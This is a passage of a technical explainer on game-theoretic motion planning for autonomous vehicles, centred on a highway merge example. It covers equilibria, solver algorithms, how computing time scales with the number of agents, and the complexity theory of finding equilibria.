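# Planning against many interacting agents: why the cost grows, and when modelling only the nearby ones is enough

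## Planning a highway merge as a game

A game-theoretic motion planner chooses a path for a robot or self-driving car by treating nearby people and vehicles as decision-makers with their own aims, who react to the robot and to each other. Computing time grows quickly with the number of decision-makers, so planners usually include only a few close neighbours in the game and handle everyone else more simply.

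In this example, a car is joining a busy three-lane highway from a slip road. It is the ego vehicle, the usual name for the vehicle whose plan the computer is working out. It is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with 150 metres of slip road left, so it has six seconds to merge. The nearest highway lane has a gap between car A in front and car B behind, but the gap is slightly too short unless B slows down. Car C is alongside B in the middle lane, and more traffic fills the third lane.

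Traffic engineers have treated this scene as a game for decades. Kita (1999), in *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, criticised many earlier studies for looking only at how highway traffic affects the merging car. The merging car also affects highway traffic, because drivers already on the highway often change lanes to give way. Kita modelled one merging car and one car already on the highway as two players and applied the model to video of a real merging section.

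### State, action, cost and horizon

A planner needs a description of the scene at each moment, called the state. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh builds the state from each vehicle's coordinates, velocity and heading, together with the road and lane boundaries. Each car needs four numbers (two coordinates, a speed and a heading), so the ego vehicle and B together need eight. An action is how much a driver steers and accelerates or brakes in one time step. A model of vehicle motion computes the next state from the current state and everyone's actions.

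The cost is a number that goes up with whatever the designer wants the car to avoid. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) mentions fuel use, passenger comfort, courtesy, lost time and safety as things it might cover, though the paper uses rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. The safety of a path for the ego vehicle depends on where B will be, so the planner cannot calculate the cost of its own options without some prediction of what B will do.

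The horizon is how far ahead the planner looks. For the interaction between two cars on a highway, Fisac and colleagues used five seconds. A five-second plan will almost certainly need revising, so planners use receding-horizon planning. They plan over the whole horizon, carry out the first step, then plan again from the new situation. The rest of the old plan, shifted forward by one step, makes a good first guess for the new one. Computing time matters because, if a step lasts a tenth of a second, the computer has about a tenth of a second to finish each plan.

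### What happens when the car noses in

Suppose the ego vehicle drifts towards the lane line to find out whether B will let it in.

Under predict-then-plan, the software first forecasts B's path and then plans around that path as if B would not react. The forecast has B keeping its speed whether the ego vehicle starts to merge or stays in its lane. The gap is therefore too short in every plan the software considers, so the ego vehicle waits. If B does brake, the next forecast will reflect it, but the software cannot plan on B braking beforehand.

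A game-based planner assigns B its own cost to minimise. This cost is small for slowing down, which delays B by a second or two, and much larger for a collision. The planner therefore predicts that B will slow and open the gap when the ego vehicle starts to move in, so it can consider merging as well as waiting. A model in which several agents act over time, each minimising a cost that depends on what the others do, is called a dynamic game. An agent, or player, can be a driver, a pedestrian or a robot.

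Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave a planner such a model of the driver. Their car merged in front of people to get them to slow down, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. These moves came out of the optimisation, and nobody had programmed them as signals. A user study suggested that real people responded as intended.

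Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, called predict-then-plan physically safe and objected mainly that it makes cars defensive and hard to read. In a dense crowd, the same caution can stop a robot altogether. More recent results, from Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, are less favourable. They ran 20 simulated on-ramp merges per planner against an approaching car whose willingness to cooperate varied from run to run. Every planner used the same prediction model and optimiser, so the differences come from how prediction feeds into planning. Predict-then-plan took 11.5 seconds on average to merge and collided in two of its 20 runs. The group's own planner, which generates a fresh range of possible reactions for each candidate move,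 took 8.3 seconds and never collided. A difference of two collisions is weak evidence about safety, but the delay is easier to believe because it fits the reasoning above.

### Merge or wait, yield or hold speed

A simplified version of the merge gives each vehicle one decision. The ego vehicle merges or waits, and B yields or holds its speed. The table shows invented but plausible values for the seconds each vehicle loses, with a near-collision counted as 50. Each cell lists the ego vehicle's loss first and B's second.

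| | B yields | B holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle merges** | 0, 2 | 50, 50 |
| **Ego vehicle waits** | 5, 2 | 5, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own plan alone. Checking the cells one at a time:

- Merge and yield is an equilibrium. The ego vehicle would go from 0 to 5 by waiting, and B would go from 2 to 50 by holding its speed.
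- Wait and hold is also an equilibrium. Merging would take the ego vehicle from 5 to 50, and yielding would cost B 2 seconds for nothing.
- Merge and hold fails, because either driver does better by backing down.
- Wait and yield fails too. B has opened a gap that nobody is using, so the ego vehicle should take it or B should close it.

In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise. If the ego vehicle merges with probability p, holding speed costs B 50p on average and yielding costs it 2, so B is indifferent when p is 0.04. If B yields with probability q, merging costs the ego vehicle 50(1 − q) on average and waiting costs it 5, so the ego vehicle is indifferent when q is 0.9. The average cost is 5 for the ego vehicle and 2 for B, as bad for each driver as the equilibrium that driver likes less, and in four encounters out of a thousand the ego vehicle merges while B holds speed.

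So the definition narrows the possibilities but doesn't determine what the ego vehicle should do. Which equilibrium is found can depend on the method used to compute it. In iterative best response, the computer fixes everyone else's choice, finds the best reply for one agent, moves on to the next agent, and repeats. When the process starts from the cell where both press on, the result depends on who replies first. If B does, it yields and the process stops at merge and yield, but if the ego vehicle does, it waits and the process stops at the other equilibrium.

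*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a softer version of this procedure. Each car has a fixed set of candidate paths, and in each round the planner raises or lowers the weight on each path according to how well it fits with what the other cars are likely to do. When a car's observed motion matches the original forecast better than the game's prediction, the planner makes smaller updates for that car and becomes more like plain predict-then-plan. On a benchmark of highly interactive lane changes, the method scored 11% better than the best earlier planners.

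Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, use a table very close to the one above, with "accelerate" in place of "hold speed", and compute its entries from the cars' speeds and distances. The entries take into account the travel time to the merge point and the square of the average acceleration needed to get there, with a penalty when both cars try to go first or both give way. A weight for driving style sets the balance between time and comfort, and the software updates it according to whether the highway car speeds up or slows down. They object that a Nash equilibrium assumes perfectly rational drivers, so they look instead for an outcome that stays stable as imperfect drivers gradually adjust their behaviour. Mustafa and colleagues have the same concern about game-based planning around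 people.

### Who commits first

In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, one agent commits first and the other responds. If the ego vehicle leads in the table above, it can predict that merging will make B yield, which costs B 2 rather than 50, and that waiting will make B hold its speed, which costs B 0 rather than 2. Merging therefore costs the ego vehicle 0 and waiting costs it 5, so it merges. If B leads, the same reasoning has B holding its speed and the ego vehicle waiting. The choice of leader determines which equilibrium results, and each leader gets the one it prefers.

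*A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (2020) applies this structure to a merging vehicle and its competitor on the main road. It adds a second decision for a car that does not merge at once, which is whether to speed up or slow down to find another opening. The weak point is the choice of leader, which Liu and colleagues call ambiguous in real traffic. A planner that wrongly treats its own car as the leader will pull out in front of a driver who does not intend to yield.

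Simulations have produced this crash. In 2018 Fisac and colleagues tested a merge in which the automated car starts behind a human-driven car in the next lane. Their planner worked well when the modelled human reacted step by step to what the automated car was doing. They then added a term that treats the human as a pure follower who knows the automated car's planned path and fully accommodates it. With that term, the automated car tried to change lanes before it had finished overtaking and hit the other car. Collisions also occurred in the 2026 merge simulations by Mustafa and colleagues, with three planners that let the automated car's plan shape the forecast but handled uncertainty about the other driver more crudely than the group's own method. These planners merged in 7.5 to 9.1 seconds, much faster than predict-then-plan, but collided in 15% to 25% of runs. The researchers attributed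 the collisions to over-optimistic predictions that the other car would yield.

### Plans fixed in advance and plans that respond

The table leaves out time. What each agent can observe during a five-second merge matters, and the two standard assumptions about this lead to different problems for the computer to solve.

In an open-loop game, every agent sees the starting state and commits to a full sequence of actions. An equilibrium for the merge is one path for the ego vehicle and one for B, each the best reply to the other. When the computer checks whether the ego vehicle could do better, it holds B's whole path fixed. An open-loop equilibrium can therefore include a merge in which B yields, but it cannot represent the ego vehicle edging into the lane at second one to make B brake at second two.

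In a feedback game, each agent sees the current state at every step, and its plan is a rule that gives an action for any state it might meet. B's rule might be to brake if the ego vehicle is over the line and to keep going otherwise. Nosing in now benefits the ego vehicle, because it changes the state B responds to.

Both approaches produce the same path when there is a single decision-maker and no surprises. *A Preview of Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories in Racing Scenarios* (2023) explains that they generally produce different paths when there are several players. *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) adds that the paths often differ greatly, except in certain zero-sum games, where one player's loss is the other's gain. A merge is not zero-sum, since a crash is bad for everyone.

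The extra realism takes more computation. Janani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games*, compare the two for games with linear motion and quadratic costs, which is about the simplest case. Finding an open-loop equilibrium among N agents requires solving N linked optimisation problems, one per agent, whereas finding a feedback equilibrium requires solving a sequence of nested equilibrium problems, one per time step, each coupling all the agents' decisions. For general motion and constraints, Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria*, found that even checking the exact conditions for a feedback equilibrium quickly becomes intractable, so they settled for an approximation.

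A compromise that takes less computation is to solve for a new open-loop equilibrium at every step, as *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* (Qiu, Ouano and colleagues, 2025) does. The ego vehicle then responds to B's braking soon after it happens, though each plan still leaves out the reactions it might provoke.

### From two cars to N

Qiu and colleagues also give the general problem in a convenient form. There are N agents and time steps k = 0 to T. Agent i chooses its own actions to minimise

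$$J^i=\sum_{k=0}^{T}\Big(c^{\,i}_k(x^i_k,u^i_k)+\sum_{j\neq i}c^{\,ij}_k(x_k,u_k)\Big)$$

while obeying the laws of motion of its own vehicle. Here $x^i_k$ and $u^i_k$ are agent i's state and action at step k, and $x_k$ and $u_k$ without the superscript are everybody's. The first term is private: keeping to a target speed, say, or avoiding harsh steering. The second adds up one shared term for each other agent j, typically a penalty that rises as i and j get close. These shared terms are what make the problem a game. Without them, every driver could plan alone.

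With A, B and C all in the game, the ego vehicle's cost has three shared terms, but the two-by-two table kept only the one for B. Leaving C out removes both its term in that cost and its own planning problem, so the model doesn't describe how C would react to anyone. This may be harmless, since C is a lane away from where the ego vehicle is heading. It could matter if B's easiest way of yielding is to move into the middle lane, because B can do that only if C makes room, and C's options depend in turn on the third lane.

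A car's sensors may pick up thirty vehicles on a busy highway, and before the car can plan a merge as a game, someone has to decide how many of them must be players. Researchers have often limited the number for convenience. Fisac and colleagues kept to two vehicles because, in practice, the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Liu and colleagues let the merging car interact only with its neighbours in the queue and assume that highway cars stay in lane. They acknowledge that this is a limitation on real multi-lane roads.

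## How computing time grows with each added agent

Computing time can grow at two very different rates as agents are added, though researchers often call both intractable. If a planner works out the best action for every situation the cars could reach, each extra car can multiply the work tens of thousands of times, so planning in any detail is already infeasible for three cars. If it looks for one equilibrium close to an initial guess, the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of cars. Solvers of this second kind planned for three agents in real time in 2019 and for eight model racing cars in 2026.

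### Working out every situation in advance

The planner that Fisac and colleagues built for two cars has two layers. A detailed layer plans the next half second, and a coarser layer covers five seconds in ten steps. The coarse layer solves a feedback game, so it needs an answer for every state the two cars might get into. It allows each state variable only a limited number of values, which turns the possible states into a grid. It then fills in the grid by dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the end of the horizon:

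1. Beyond the last time step, every state is worth zero to both drivers.
2. At the last time step, the computer takes each state on the grid and tries every action of the automated car with every action of the human driver. For each pair of actions, it adds the immediate reward to the value of the state the cars would reach next.
3. It turns the human driver's totals into probabilities. Better actions get higher probabilities, but the driver may still make a mistake.
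4. It averages the automated car's totals over those probabilities, picks the action with the highest average, and stores what the state is worth to each driver.
5. It moves one time step earlier and repeats steps 2 to 4 with the stored values, until it reaches the present.

The number of calculations is the number of grid states, times the number of actions for each car, times the number of time steps:

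$$|S|\times|A_{\text{auto}}|\times|A_{\text{human}}|\times K$$

A full description of two cars has eight state variables, which was too many for the coarse layer. Fisac and colleagues kept three: the distance between the cars along the road, the difference in their speeds, and the automated car's position across the road. Their grid had 101 × 17 × 43 points, or about 74,000 states. A second version also let the human driver change lanes, which added a fourth variable. Even with coarser spacing for the other three, the grid tripled to about 227,000 states. They computed both solutions beforehand, and the car looked up the values as it drove.

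Suppose we make none of these simplifications, and each car has four state variables with 10 values each and can choose among 5 actions. One car then has 10⁴ possible states. The table gives the computing time for ten time steps on a computer that does a billion of these calculations per second.

| Cars | Grid states | Joint actions per state | Calculations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁸ | 25 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 25 seconds |
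| 3 | 10¹² | 125 | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ | 14 days |
| 4 | 10¹⁶ | 625 | 6.25 × 10¹⁹ | 2,000 years |

Each extra car multiplies the number of states by 10,000 and the number of joint actions by 5, so the number of state-action pairs grows by a factor of 50,000. The actions alone become a problem in larger groups, since ten cars with 5 actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions in every state. Ten values per variable is also coarse, because on a 150-metre stretch of road it locates each car only to the nearest 15 metres or so.

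This growth is why Fisac and colleagues kept to pairs of cars, though they hoped that newer prediction methods might make larger groups possible.

### Searching near a first guess

*Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) presents iLQGames, a solver that doesn't use a grid. It starts with a guess at every agent's strategy and improves it in rounds. In each round, it simulates the scene to get one path per agent. Near those paths, it replaces the equations of motion with linear ones and the cost functions with quadratic ones. The simplified game can be solved exactly and efficiently, and the solver moves every agent's strategy a small step towards that solution. The steps have to be small because the approximation holds only near the current paths, and full steps often made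 the solver diverge.

iLQGames still produces a feedback strategy, so the exponential growth in the previous method comes from covering the whole grid, which feedback games don't always require. But its strategies are reliable only near the final paths, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues point out that the result is not always an equilibrium of the original game.

Most researchers simplify further and solve for open-loop plans because feedback games are much harder to compute, according to *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026). ALGAMES (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) is a well-known open-loop solver. It enforces hard limits, such as a minimum distance between cars, which iLQGames can only approximate with large penalties.

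ALGAMES relies on a standard fact about optimisation. At the best plan for one agent, with the others' plans fixed, no small change reduces that agent's cost any further. This gives a set of equations for each agent, and at an equilibrium everybody's equations hold at once. The solver finds such a point by Newton's method: it approximates the equations by linear ones, solves those, updates the plans and repeats. For the ego vehicle E and cars B and C from the merge example, the linear system has this form:

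$$\begin{bmatrix}H_{EE}&H_{EB}&H_{EC}\\H_{BE}&H_{BB}&H_{BC}\\H_{CE}&H_{CB}&H_{CC}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\delta_E\\\delta_B\\\delta_C\end{bmatrix}=-\begin{bmatrix}g_E\\g_B\\g_C\end{bmatrix}$$

Here $g_E$ measures how far the ego vehicle's equations are from holding, and $\delta_E$ is the correction to its plan. The block $H_{EB}$ describes how the ego vehicle's equations change when B's plan changes. If all the off-diagonal blocks were zero, the computer could solve for each car separately, and twice as many cars would take twice as long. Interactions between cars make those blocks nonzero, so the computer has to solve for all the plans together.

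The cubic growth comes from solving this system. With m unknowns, the usual method removes one unknown at a time by subtracting a multiple of its row from every other row. There are about m rows with about m entries each, so removing one unknown takes about m² operations, and removing all of them takes about m³. If each of N agents has d variables at each of T time steps, then m = NdT. The cost would be proportional to (NdT)³, but a car's state depends directly only on its state one step earlier. The computer can therefore work through the horizon step by step, with only Nd unknowns at a time:

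$$\text{cost per round}\;\propto\;T\,(Nd)^3$$

Le Cleac'h and colleagues report the same scaling for ALGAMES: the computing time per round grows linearly with the number of time steps and with the cube of the number of players. Going from 4 agents to 20 therefore makes each round take 5³ = 125 times as long. A plan that took 50 milliseconds would take more than six seconds, which is far too slow for driving. The increase is still much smaller than on the grid above, where the same change would multiply the work by about 10⁷⁵.

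The guaranteed bound for iLQGames is looser. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues put the cost per time step at N³n³, where N is the number of agents and n is the number of state variables for all agents combined. Since n also increases with each agent, this bound grows much faster than the cube of N. In practice the growth seems milder. Qiu and colleagues plotted solve times for a navigation game against the number of players and describe the growth as cubic.

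### Measured solve times

A planner has about 100 milliseconds to produce each plan. In 2019, iLQGames took just under 250 milliseconds to solve an intersection problem with two cars and a pedestrian from scratch, on one thread of a 2017 laptop. It was faster when it could start from its previous solution. In a test with a small robot and two people walking across a room, it replanned in under 50 milliseconds.

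This margin can disappear quickly. In the 2021 comparison by Le Cleac'h and colleagues, ALGAMES solved a ramp merge in 38 milliseconds for two cars and 89 for three, but needed 860 for four. In a replanning loop at the ramp, it updated its plan in 14 milliseconds on average, or 69 times per second. With that average, the standard deviation of 72 milliseconds means that at least one update took more than a third of a second. A car needs its plan on time at every step, so the slowest updates matter more than the average.

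Solvers have improved since then, especially in model-car racing. Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery*, wrote that controlling more than four agents in a dynamic task "remains elusive". They then raced six miniature cars with a planner that took 120 milliseconds on average. In the same month, Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *PDO-Split*, raced eight cars and computed each joint plan in less than 200 milliseconds.

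Other recent planners are slower. *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (2026) describes a planner that lists the ways the agents could pass one another, then solves a potential game. This kind of game should be easier to solve than most, because a computer can find its equilibria by minimising one shared function. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) gives times for unoptimised code that simulates drivers and does not have to run fast enough to control a car.

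All times in the table are in milliseconds.

| Solver and scene | 2 agents | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iLQGames, ramp merge (Le Cleac'h and colleagues) | 104 | 197 | 705 | | | |
| ALGAMES, ramp merge (Le Cleac'h and colleagues) | 38 | 89 | 860 | | | |
| iLQGames, intersection (Le Cleac'h and colleagues) | 752 | 362 | 1,905 | | | |
| ALGAMES, intersection (Le Cleac'h and colleagues) | 50 | 116 | 509 | | | |
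| Navigation, game solver only (*Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation*) | | 28 | 52 | 181 | 308 | |
| Navigation, whole planner (*Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation*) | | 44 | 74 | 232 | 1,269 | |
| Driver simulation (*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions*) | 1,900 | 5,200 | 10,400 | | | |
| Model-car racing (Zhang and Tsiotras) | | | | | 120 | |
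| Model-car racing (Zhang and colleagues) | | | | | | under 200 |

These times come from different scenes and computers, so the rows are more useful for seeing growth than for ranking the solvers. Under the cubic rule, doubling the number of agents should multiply the computing time by eight. Going from two agents to four actually multiplied it by about 5 for the driver simulation, 7 for iLQGames at the ramp, 10 for ALGAMES at the intersection and 23 for ALGAMES at the ramp.

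The rule covers a single round, but the number of rounds also varies. Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that it doesn't depend on the size of the game if the first guess is close to a solution, but a close guess is harder to find when many cars are manoeuvring around each other. Settings also affect computing time. At the intersection, iLQGames took twice as long for two agents as for three because the two-agent case needed a heavier penalty to keep the agents apart.

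In the navigation planner, most of the computing time for six agents went on the steps before solving the game. Listing the ways the agents could pass each other took 337 milliseconds, up from 30 for five agents, and filtering the list took 624, up from 21. If each pair of agents can pass in two ways, three agents have up to 8 combinations and six have up to 32,768. The combined time for six agents also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about two seconds. The paper concludes that the approach becomes intractable with well over five agents.

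The driver simulation gives some idea of how much the extra computing improves the plans. In 93–94% of cases where the game solver converged, a driver could not cut their cost by more than 1% by changing only their own plan. When each driver planned independently, this was true of only 58–60%.

### What multiplies the cost

The times above are for games in which all agents choose at once and the planner knows what each agent wants. Planning takes more computation if either condition doesn't hold.

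In a leader-follower game, the leader has to predict the follower's response to every plan it considers. This puts one optimisation inside another:

$$u_A^*=\arg\max_{u_A}\;R_A\big(x,\,u_A,\,u_H^*(x,u_A)\big)$$

Here $R_A$ is the automated car's reward, $x$ is the state, and $u_H^*(x,u_A)$ is the human driver's best response to the plan $u_A$. If the automated car tries 50 plans and each response takes 50 rounds to compute, one decision takes 2,500 rounds. With several human drivers who also respond to each other, computing their responses means solving a game.

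Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*. Automated cars can follow each other closely, so a road holds more vehicles if they travel in a group. In the paper's simulations, automated cars used small manoeuvres to get human drivers to change lanes and make room. The controller could in theory influence several people at once, but the nested optimisation was "very computationally intensive", so each automated car modelled its influence on one human driver and treated everyone else's actions as fixed, including those of other automated cars. In the merge example, the ego vehicle could plan on B slowing down but would assume that C carries on regardless.

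In *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*, Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026) replace the opponent's optimisation with a function learned from data, so the planner can look up an approximate response instead of solving for it. They tested the idea on a two-player racing game, which doesn't show whether such a function can be learned for many agents, when each agent's response depends on all the others.

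In iterated best response, agents take turns replying to each other's latest plans. The computer solves only single-agent problems, so the work per round grows in proportion to the number of agents rather than its cube. But nobody can predict how many rounds it will need, and convergence is guaranteed only under very restrictive conditions. When Le Cleac'h and colleagues compared it with ALGAMES on a simple problem, ALGAMES reached a precise solution 4 to 10 times faster, and they found that it remained much faster even with many players. Iterated best response may still be preferable when a rough answer after a few rounds is enough.

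In real traffic, uncertainty about what the others want is probably the most serious source of added computing time. If five nearby drivers might each hold their speed, yield or change lanes, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations to plan for. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) reduces this number by treating each possible intention of each agent as a separate player. Five agents with three intentions each become 15 players, which under the cubic rule still take about 27 times as much work as five. In the paper's tests on such games, iLQGames took far longer than the other methods. It finished in a reasonable time in only a few cases, and its plans in those cases were poor. The methods that performed well all used the potential-game shortcut.

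Schweppe and Schmuck (2025), in *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, also found existing solvers too slow for planning over several possible intentions, and wrote an approximate one to run in real time. Planning is harder still when players cannot always see each other, as in *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025), where the planner tracks many guesses about where everyone might be. The number of possible situations grows exponentially with how far ahead it plans, and the method did not yet run in real time.

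### What faster computers could change

Fisac and colleagues call the grid method "extremely parallelizable" because the computer can update every state in a time step independently of the others. With one processor per state, the computing time would depend only on the number of steps. They expected advances in automotive computers to make their two-car game solvable while driving, which is plausible for a grid of 227,000 states. Faster hardware doesn't help much with more cars, since each extra car in the example above needs 50,000 times the computing power, and even a computer a thousand times faster could not handle one more at the same level of detail.

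Faster computation helps much more when a solver's computing time grows with the cube of the number of agents. A tenfold gain in speed lets the planner include about 2.2 times as many agents in the same time, and a 125-fold gain takes it from 4 agents to 20. The eight-car result from Zhang and colleagues is the best evidence for optimism. Their solver relies on drivers mostly sharing the goal of avoiding a crash. It separates the large matrix into a symmetric part, which reflects shared interests, and a remainder, which reflects conflict. The symmetric part takes less computation to solve, and the solver can reuse that work while it makes small corrections for the conflict. In simulated highway merges, the conflict was so weak that it needed hardly any correction.

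The simulated benchmarks ran on a single thread of an Intel i7-7700K, a desktop processor from 2017, and started with the cars unusually close together. On the real track, the cars were more spread out and the solver was faster. A modern processor may therefore already be able to meet the 100-millisecond deadline for eight cars in ordinary traffic. But if eight cars take 200 milliseconds, the cubic rule gives about ten seconds for thirty, so the planner would have to become a hundred times faster to meet the same deadline.

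Sparsity could close part of that gap. If most pairs of cars don't affect each other directly, most blocks in the matrix are zero, and the computer can skip them. Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, explain that computing time then depends on how many entries become non-zero as the computer eliminates unknowns, and is cubic only in the worst case. The best case is a single line of cars in which each driver responds only to the cars directly ahead and behind. The computer can then eliminate the unknowns one car at a time, and computing time grows in proportion to the number of cars.

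Going car by car saves less than it seems to, because it gives up the saving from going step by step through time. The cost becomes proportional to N(Td)³ instead of T(Nd)³, and the two are equal when there are as many cars as time steps. For thirty cars and a 20-step plan, going car by car would reduce the work by a little more than half. Sparse solvers can find better orders than either of these, but several lanes of traffic also create more links than a single line does. ALGAMES includes a minimum-distance rule for every pair of cars, or 190 pairs for 20 cars, so to get the zeros, someone has to decide which pairs are safe to ignore.

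Even on a faster computer, the solver may fail to find an answer. In the simulated merges that Zhang and Tsiotras ran for their six-car planner, a smaller share of runs converged as the number of cars rose from two to eight. Among the runs that did converge, the share in which every driver's plan passed a check that it was at least locally the best reply also fell. Extra processors can help by trying several first guesses at once. The six-car planner runs two solvers side by side, one starting from no steering or acceleration and the other from a simulated lap that ignores the other cars. Neither starts from the previous plan, because when several rivals are close together, doing so can make a car keep trying to squeeze through a gap when it should go around.

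## Many possible outcomes, and what complexity theory shows

A crowded scene usually has many equilibria, so the planner still has to choose among them even if its solver returns one within 100 milliseconds. Even the two-car merge between the ego vehicle and B had two equilibria in which neither car randomises. As cars are added, the number of possible outcomes can grow much faster than the time needed to compute one.

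### Counting the outcomes

If ten cars approach a junction without lights and only one can occupy the middle at a time, they can pass through it in 10! = 3,628,800 orders.

In the worst case, every one of these orders is an equilibrium. Suppose each car needs at least five seconds to reach the point, cars must pass two seconds apart, and drivers who are safe care only about delay. The cars then pass at 5, 7, 9 seconds and so on up to 23. In any order, no driver can go earlier without coming too close to another car, so nobody gains by changing plan alone. The delays add up to 90 seconds in every order, so comparing totals doesn't help to choose one.

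The road layout usually rules out most orders. If the ten cars are in two lanes of five and nobody overtakes, the order depends only on which five of the ten places go to the first lane, and there are 252 ways to choose them. A single car joining a line of nine has ten possible places. With two lanes, the number of orders still grows exponentially as both lanes get longer, and ten cars in each lane can interleave in 184,756 ways.

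A solver that improves a first guess in small steps normally keeps the order in that guess. To swap two cars, it would have to pass through plans in which they overlap, where the collision penalty is highest. It can even get stuck in a clearly bad order. Suppose the ego vehicle could reach the point in 5 seconds and another car in 9, but the first guess has the other car going first. The ego vehicle then passes at 11 seconds. Going slightly earlier would bring it too close to the other car, so no small change helps and the solver stops. This is only a local equilibrium, because the ego vehicle would do much better by going at 5 seconds.

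The planner could solve the game once for each order and compare the results. At 100 milliseconds per game, 252 orders take 25 seconds and 3,628,800 take about four days.

Unknown intentions add a second kind of uncertainty. With the same three options per driver, four cars have 81 combinations of intentions and ten cars have 59,049. Each combination is a different game, which may have several equilibria. Multiplying the number of combinations by the number of equilibria would overstate the problem, because a car that changes lanes may no longer pass through the conflict point. But the planner can't pick the most convenient combination, because it doesn't know what the other drivers intend.

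### When two cars settle on different equilibria

Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, list three obstacles to solving a driving game with several players. There may be no equilibrium in which no player randomises, the solving procedure may never settle, and choosing between several equilibria is often not straightforward. They work with potential games, which always have at least one equilibrium in which no player randomises.

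The shared function of a potential game also suggests a rule for choosing. It changes by exactly as much as a driver's own cost whenever that driver alone changes plan. The merge table happens to have such a function:

| | B yields | B holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle merges** | 0 | 48 |
| **Ego vehicle waits** | 5 | 3 |

For example, if the ego vehicle merges and B switches from yielding to holding speed, B's cost rises from 2 to 50 and the shared function also rises by 48. Both equilibria are low points of the function. The one where the ego vehicle merges and B yields is lower, so both cars will agree on it if they always choose the lowest point.

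The two vehicles choose the same equilibrium only if they use the same numbers. Suppose B is in a hurry and counts yielding as a 6-second loss, rather than the 2 seconds the ego vehicle assumes. In B's version of the table, wait and hold has a value of −1, which is now the lowest. The ego vehicle merges, B holds its speed, and they nearly collide, even though both followed the same rule and each chose its part of an equilibrium.

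Liu and colleagues also define a robustness margin, which is how wrong the assumed costs can be before the computed equilibrium stops being one. This margin doesn't protect against the failure above, because merge and yield remains an equilibrium until B's cost of yielding exceeds 50 seconds, but the lowest point moves once that cost exceeds 5 seconds.

Replanning ten times a second gives the ego vehicle a chance to detect that B isn't slowing and to back off. But both cars may back off and then both go again, as people do when they meet in a corridor, and on a slip road they have only a few seconds to settle who goes first.

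### How hard it is to find any equilibrium

Complexity theorists study how the work needed to solve a problem, in the worst case, grows with the length of its description. They usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. Many well-known hard problems are NP-complete, but this label doesn't suit the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium. NP-complete problems seem to be hard in large part because a solution may not exist, whereas Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if players may randomise.

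Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, therefore used a class of problems called PPAD, in which a particular argument guarantees that a solution exists. The argument is like following a route on an enormous map of one-way streets, where each junction has at most one street in and one street out. One known junction has a street out but none in. The route from there can't loop back on itself, so it must end. A computer can quickly look up the streets at any junction, but the route may pass through exponentially many junctions, and nobody knows a method that always finds the end in polynomial time. PPAD contains every problem that a computer can efficiently translate into this search.

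Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in a three-player game is PPAD-complete, which means that the problem is in the class PPAD and that an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every other problem in the class. The theorem concerns very close approximations, because the exact equilibrium probabilities can be irrational in games with three or more players.

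This theorem doesn't show that the number of agents causes the difficulty, though papers on motion planning cite it as a reason to limit that number. For example, *Local Non-Cooperative Games with Principled Player Selection for Scalable Motion Planning* (Chahine, Firoozi and colleagues, 2023) cites it to say that game-theoretic planning is intractable when many agents interact. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) recounts that the first proof needed four players, later proofs needed only three, and Chen and Deng then proved the result for two. Daskalakis and colleagues also showed how to efficiently convert a game with any fixed number of players greater than three into a three-player game.

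In the worst case, even a game between just the ego vehicle and B is hard if each has enough options. The number of options grows quickly with the number of time steps. A car that chooses among five actions at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible plans. The worst case may be rare, however. Daskalakis and colleagues describe the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player games, as apparently efficient in practice. Drivers' objectives are also far from arbitrary, since everybody wants to avoid a crash.

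### What grows with the number of agents

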